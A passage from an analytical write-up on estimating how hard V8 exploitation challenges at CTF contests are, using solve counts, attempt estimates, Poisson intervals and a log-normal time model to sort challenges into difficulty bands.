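A team with an even chance of solving A would have a 10% chance of solving B. But this estimate counts all 18 teams that didn't solve B as failures, even if some never tried it. If all 20 teams tried A and only four tried B, the odds for B are 2 to 2, and the two challenges look equally hard. The four that tried B were probably better than average at V8, though. If their ability was one logit above that of the rest, B is one logit harder than A.

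An evaluator who doesn't know which teams tried B should therefore calculate the gap twice, once counting skipped challenges as failures and once leaving them out. The true gap will usually lie between the two results, which in this example are 2.2 and 0 logits. Chance adds more uncertainty. If skipped challenges count as failures, there are 20 attempts at each challenge and the 95% interval for the gap is about 0.5 to 3.9 logits. If they are left out, there are only four attempts at B and the interval is about −2.1 to 2.1.

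There is no shortage of shared names. Of the top 20 teams at Google CTF 2024, 15 also appear on the 2023 scoreboard, and 11 of the 19 leading teams listed for PlaidCTF 2024 played at Google CTF that June. The names are less stable than they look, however:

| Team | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| FluxFingers | 225th at Google CTF 2023 | 20th at Google CTF 2024 |
| vh++ | 15th at Google CTF 2023 | 140th at Google CTF 2024 |
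| Tower of Hanoi | 14th at PlaidCTF 2024 | 260th at Google CTF 2024 |
| SNHT | 138th at Google CTF 2024 | 8th at Google CTF 2025 |

Tower of Hanoi's two results are ten weeks apart. Its members can't have lost that much skill in that time, so most of them presumably didn't play in June. Teams also merge. "FluxKITtens :3", sixth on CTFtime's scoreboard for Google CTF 2025, was apparently FluxFingers together with KITCTF. An evaluator should use results on other challenges to decide which teams changed this sharply in strength and drop them, because dropping teams based on their V8 result would bias the comparison.

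Giving each team a single ability also describes V8 specialists poorly. *Google CTF 2022 d8* is by an r3kapig player who solved d8 after failing at OCR, which dozens of teams solved. Linking contests through their exploitation challenges alone would be better, although a typical contest has only a handful. Web challenges are a particularly bad guide. *google zer0pts imaginary ctf 2023 writeup* (2023) reports seven solves for POSTVIEWER V2, a web challenge at Google CTF 2023 that the writer found so layered that he lost track of what he was doing. Those seven solves probably came from many more attempts than seven V8 solves would have.

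Linking competitions requires a record of which team solved which challenge. That record is missing for Google CTF and PlaidCTF, since CTFtime's scoreboards have only totals. The organisers of the DEF CON qualifiers published individual submissions for 2019 to 2021, so the method could work there, at least for teams that entered in more than one year.

Another option is to have the same people attempt challenges from several contests. pwn.college's archive covers PlaidCTF challenges from 2018 to 2021. Players there have no contest deadline and can read the write-ups, so their results wouldn't match contest conditions. The results could still show which of two old challenges the same group finds harder.

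### How much a solve count can vary by chance

If the same teams played a contest again, the solve count would change. A specialist might fall ill, or somebody might find the right idea an hour before the end instead of an hour after. When many teams each have a small chance of success, the Poisson distribution describes this variation and gives a 95% interval for the average count over many repeats. The lower limit is the average that would give a 2.5% chance of the observed count or higher, and the upper limit is the average that would give a 2.5% chance of the observed count or lower.

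| Solves | 95% interval for the average |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.7 |
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 |
| 3 | 0.6 to 8.8 |
| 8 | 3.5 to 15.8 |
| 29 | 19.4 to 41.7 |

The intervals for 3 and 8 solves overlap from 3.5 to 8.8, but a direct test is a better way to judge whether the counts differ by more than chance. If each of 11 solves is equally likely to go to either of two challenges, a split at least as uneven as 8 to 3 happens 23% of the time. If one challenge has 3 solves, the other would need 12 for the chance of a split at least that uneven to fall below 5%.

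Differences that large are uncommon between V8 challenges. The d8 version of 0CTF/TCTF's 2020 challenge had 29 solves and the full browser version had two, a gap far larger than chance would explain. Chance could explain the gap between most other pairs, including the two MIP challenges, which had nine and four solves. The intervals are also slightly too narrow because teams' solves aren't fully independent; for example, a well-timed blog post can help several teams at once.

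### A procedure for difficulty bands

These errors are too large for an exact ranking of V8 challenges, but sorting them into broad bands is realistic. Each band should be about as wide as the uncertainty in a good estimate. One reasonable set is under 4 hours, 4 to 16, 16 to 64 and over 64, measured by the time a typical team would need among all serious contenders, including those that run out of time.

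The log-normal model can turn a solve count into such a time. If s of n serious attempts succeed and each team has h hours to spend, then:

    typical time = h × e^(−z), where Φ(z) = s / n

Suppose that h is 24 hours, half of a 48-hour contest. If half of the attempts succeed, the typical time is also 24 hours. It is 12 hours if three-quarters succeed and 86 if one in ten does. The full procedure is:

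1. Group the challenges by what solvers received and had to do, including any public fix or test, the V8 sandbox, the target (d8 or the browser) and possible AI help. Compare challenges only within a group.
2. Find the solve count, from the final points if necessary. If some solutions were unintended, repeat the later steps without them.
3. Choose a low and a high figure for the number of serious attempts. The low figure should cover at least the solvers and any failures that players have reported. For the high figure, count the teams that solved some other hard exploitation challenge.
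4. Estimate how many hours those teams had left for the challenge.
5. Calculate the typical time for both numbers of attempts, then again for both ends of the 95% interval around each success rate.
6. If solvers have published their working times, make a separate estimate from those. If records of individual solves exist, check the order of the challenges through shared teams.
7. Report every band that the result reaches, together with the assumptions.

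The next table applies this to the earlier cases that have enough data. It assumes a log standard deviation of 1 throughout and, for the three cases with solve counts, 24 hours per attempt. The numbers of attempts at Krautflare and the 0CTF d8 version are guesses. For the full browser version, seven is the number of teams that solved the sandbox escape by itself, and 29 is the number that solved the d8 version.

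| Case | Evidence | Typical time | Range including chance | Bands for the typical time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krautflare, 2018 | 3 solves, 5 to 20 attempts | 19 to 68 hours | 5 to 153 hours | 16 to 64, or just over |
| 0CTF, d8 version, 2020 | 29 solves, 35 to 80 attempts | 9 to 34 hours | 5 to 46 hours | 4 to 16, or 16 to 64 |
| 0CTF, full browser, 2020 | 2 solves, 7 to 29 attempts | 42 to 106 hours | 14 to 261 hours | 16 to 64, or over 64 |
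| d8, Google CTF 2022 | One solver, at most 14 hours | 14 to 37 hours | 2 to 99 hours | 4 to 16, or 16 to 64 |
| First v8CTF exploit, 2023 | One person, 36 to 48 hours | 36 to 48 hours | 5 to 341 hours | 16 to 64 |

For d8, the figure is 14 hours if the r3kapig player was a typical contender and 37 hours if he was the second fastest of ten. The v8CTF exploit fits in one band only because the table ignores the fact that madStacks chose the bug. The exploit also belongs in a different group because of the V8 sandbox and the reliability rule.

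Three solves and a guessed number of attempts are enough to rule out the lowest band for Krautflare, though its range covers parts of three others. The two 0CTF versions overlap in the table, but the full version is clearly harder because it has nearly the same bug and more obstacles. Comparisons within one contest are generally more reliable than the bands suggest, because a wrong guess about hours moves both challenges in the same direction.

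Four other cases have no band yet. CTFtime has no solve count for "roll a d8", and OmniTmizer's final count is still unknown. The openECSC challenge has no release time or estimate of attempts, and AI may have done some of the work on MIP.

DownUnderCTF's 2023 V8 challenge could probably work better than all of these, because its records lack only the number of teams that tried and failed.

The number of teams that worked on a challenge is very useful for estimating how long it typically takes to solve. If an evaluator knew that ten teams had each spent 24 hours on a challenge and five had solved it, they would estimate a typical time of 24 hours, with a 95% range of a factor of 2.4 either way. Timing five specialists until they all finished would give almost the same precision. Organisers could collect this number by asking every team, when the contest closes, which challenges it had worked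 on for more than a few hours.
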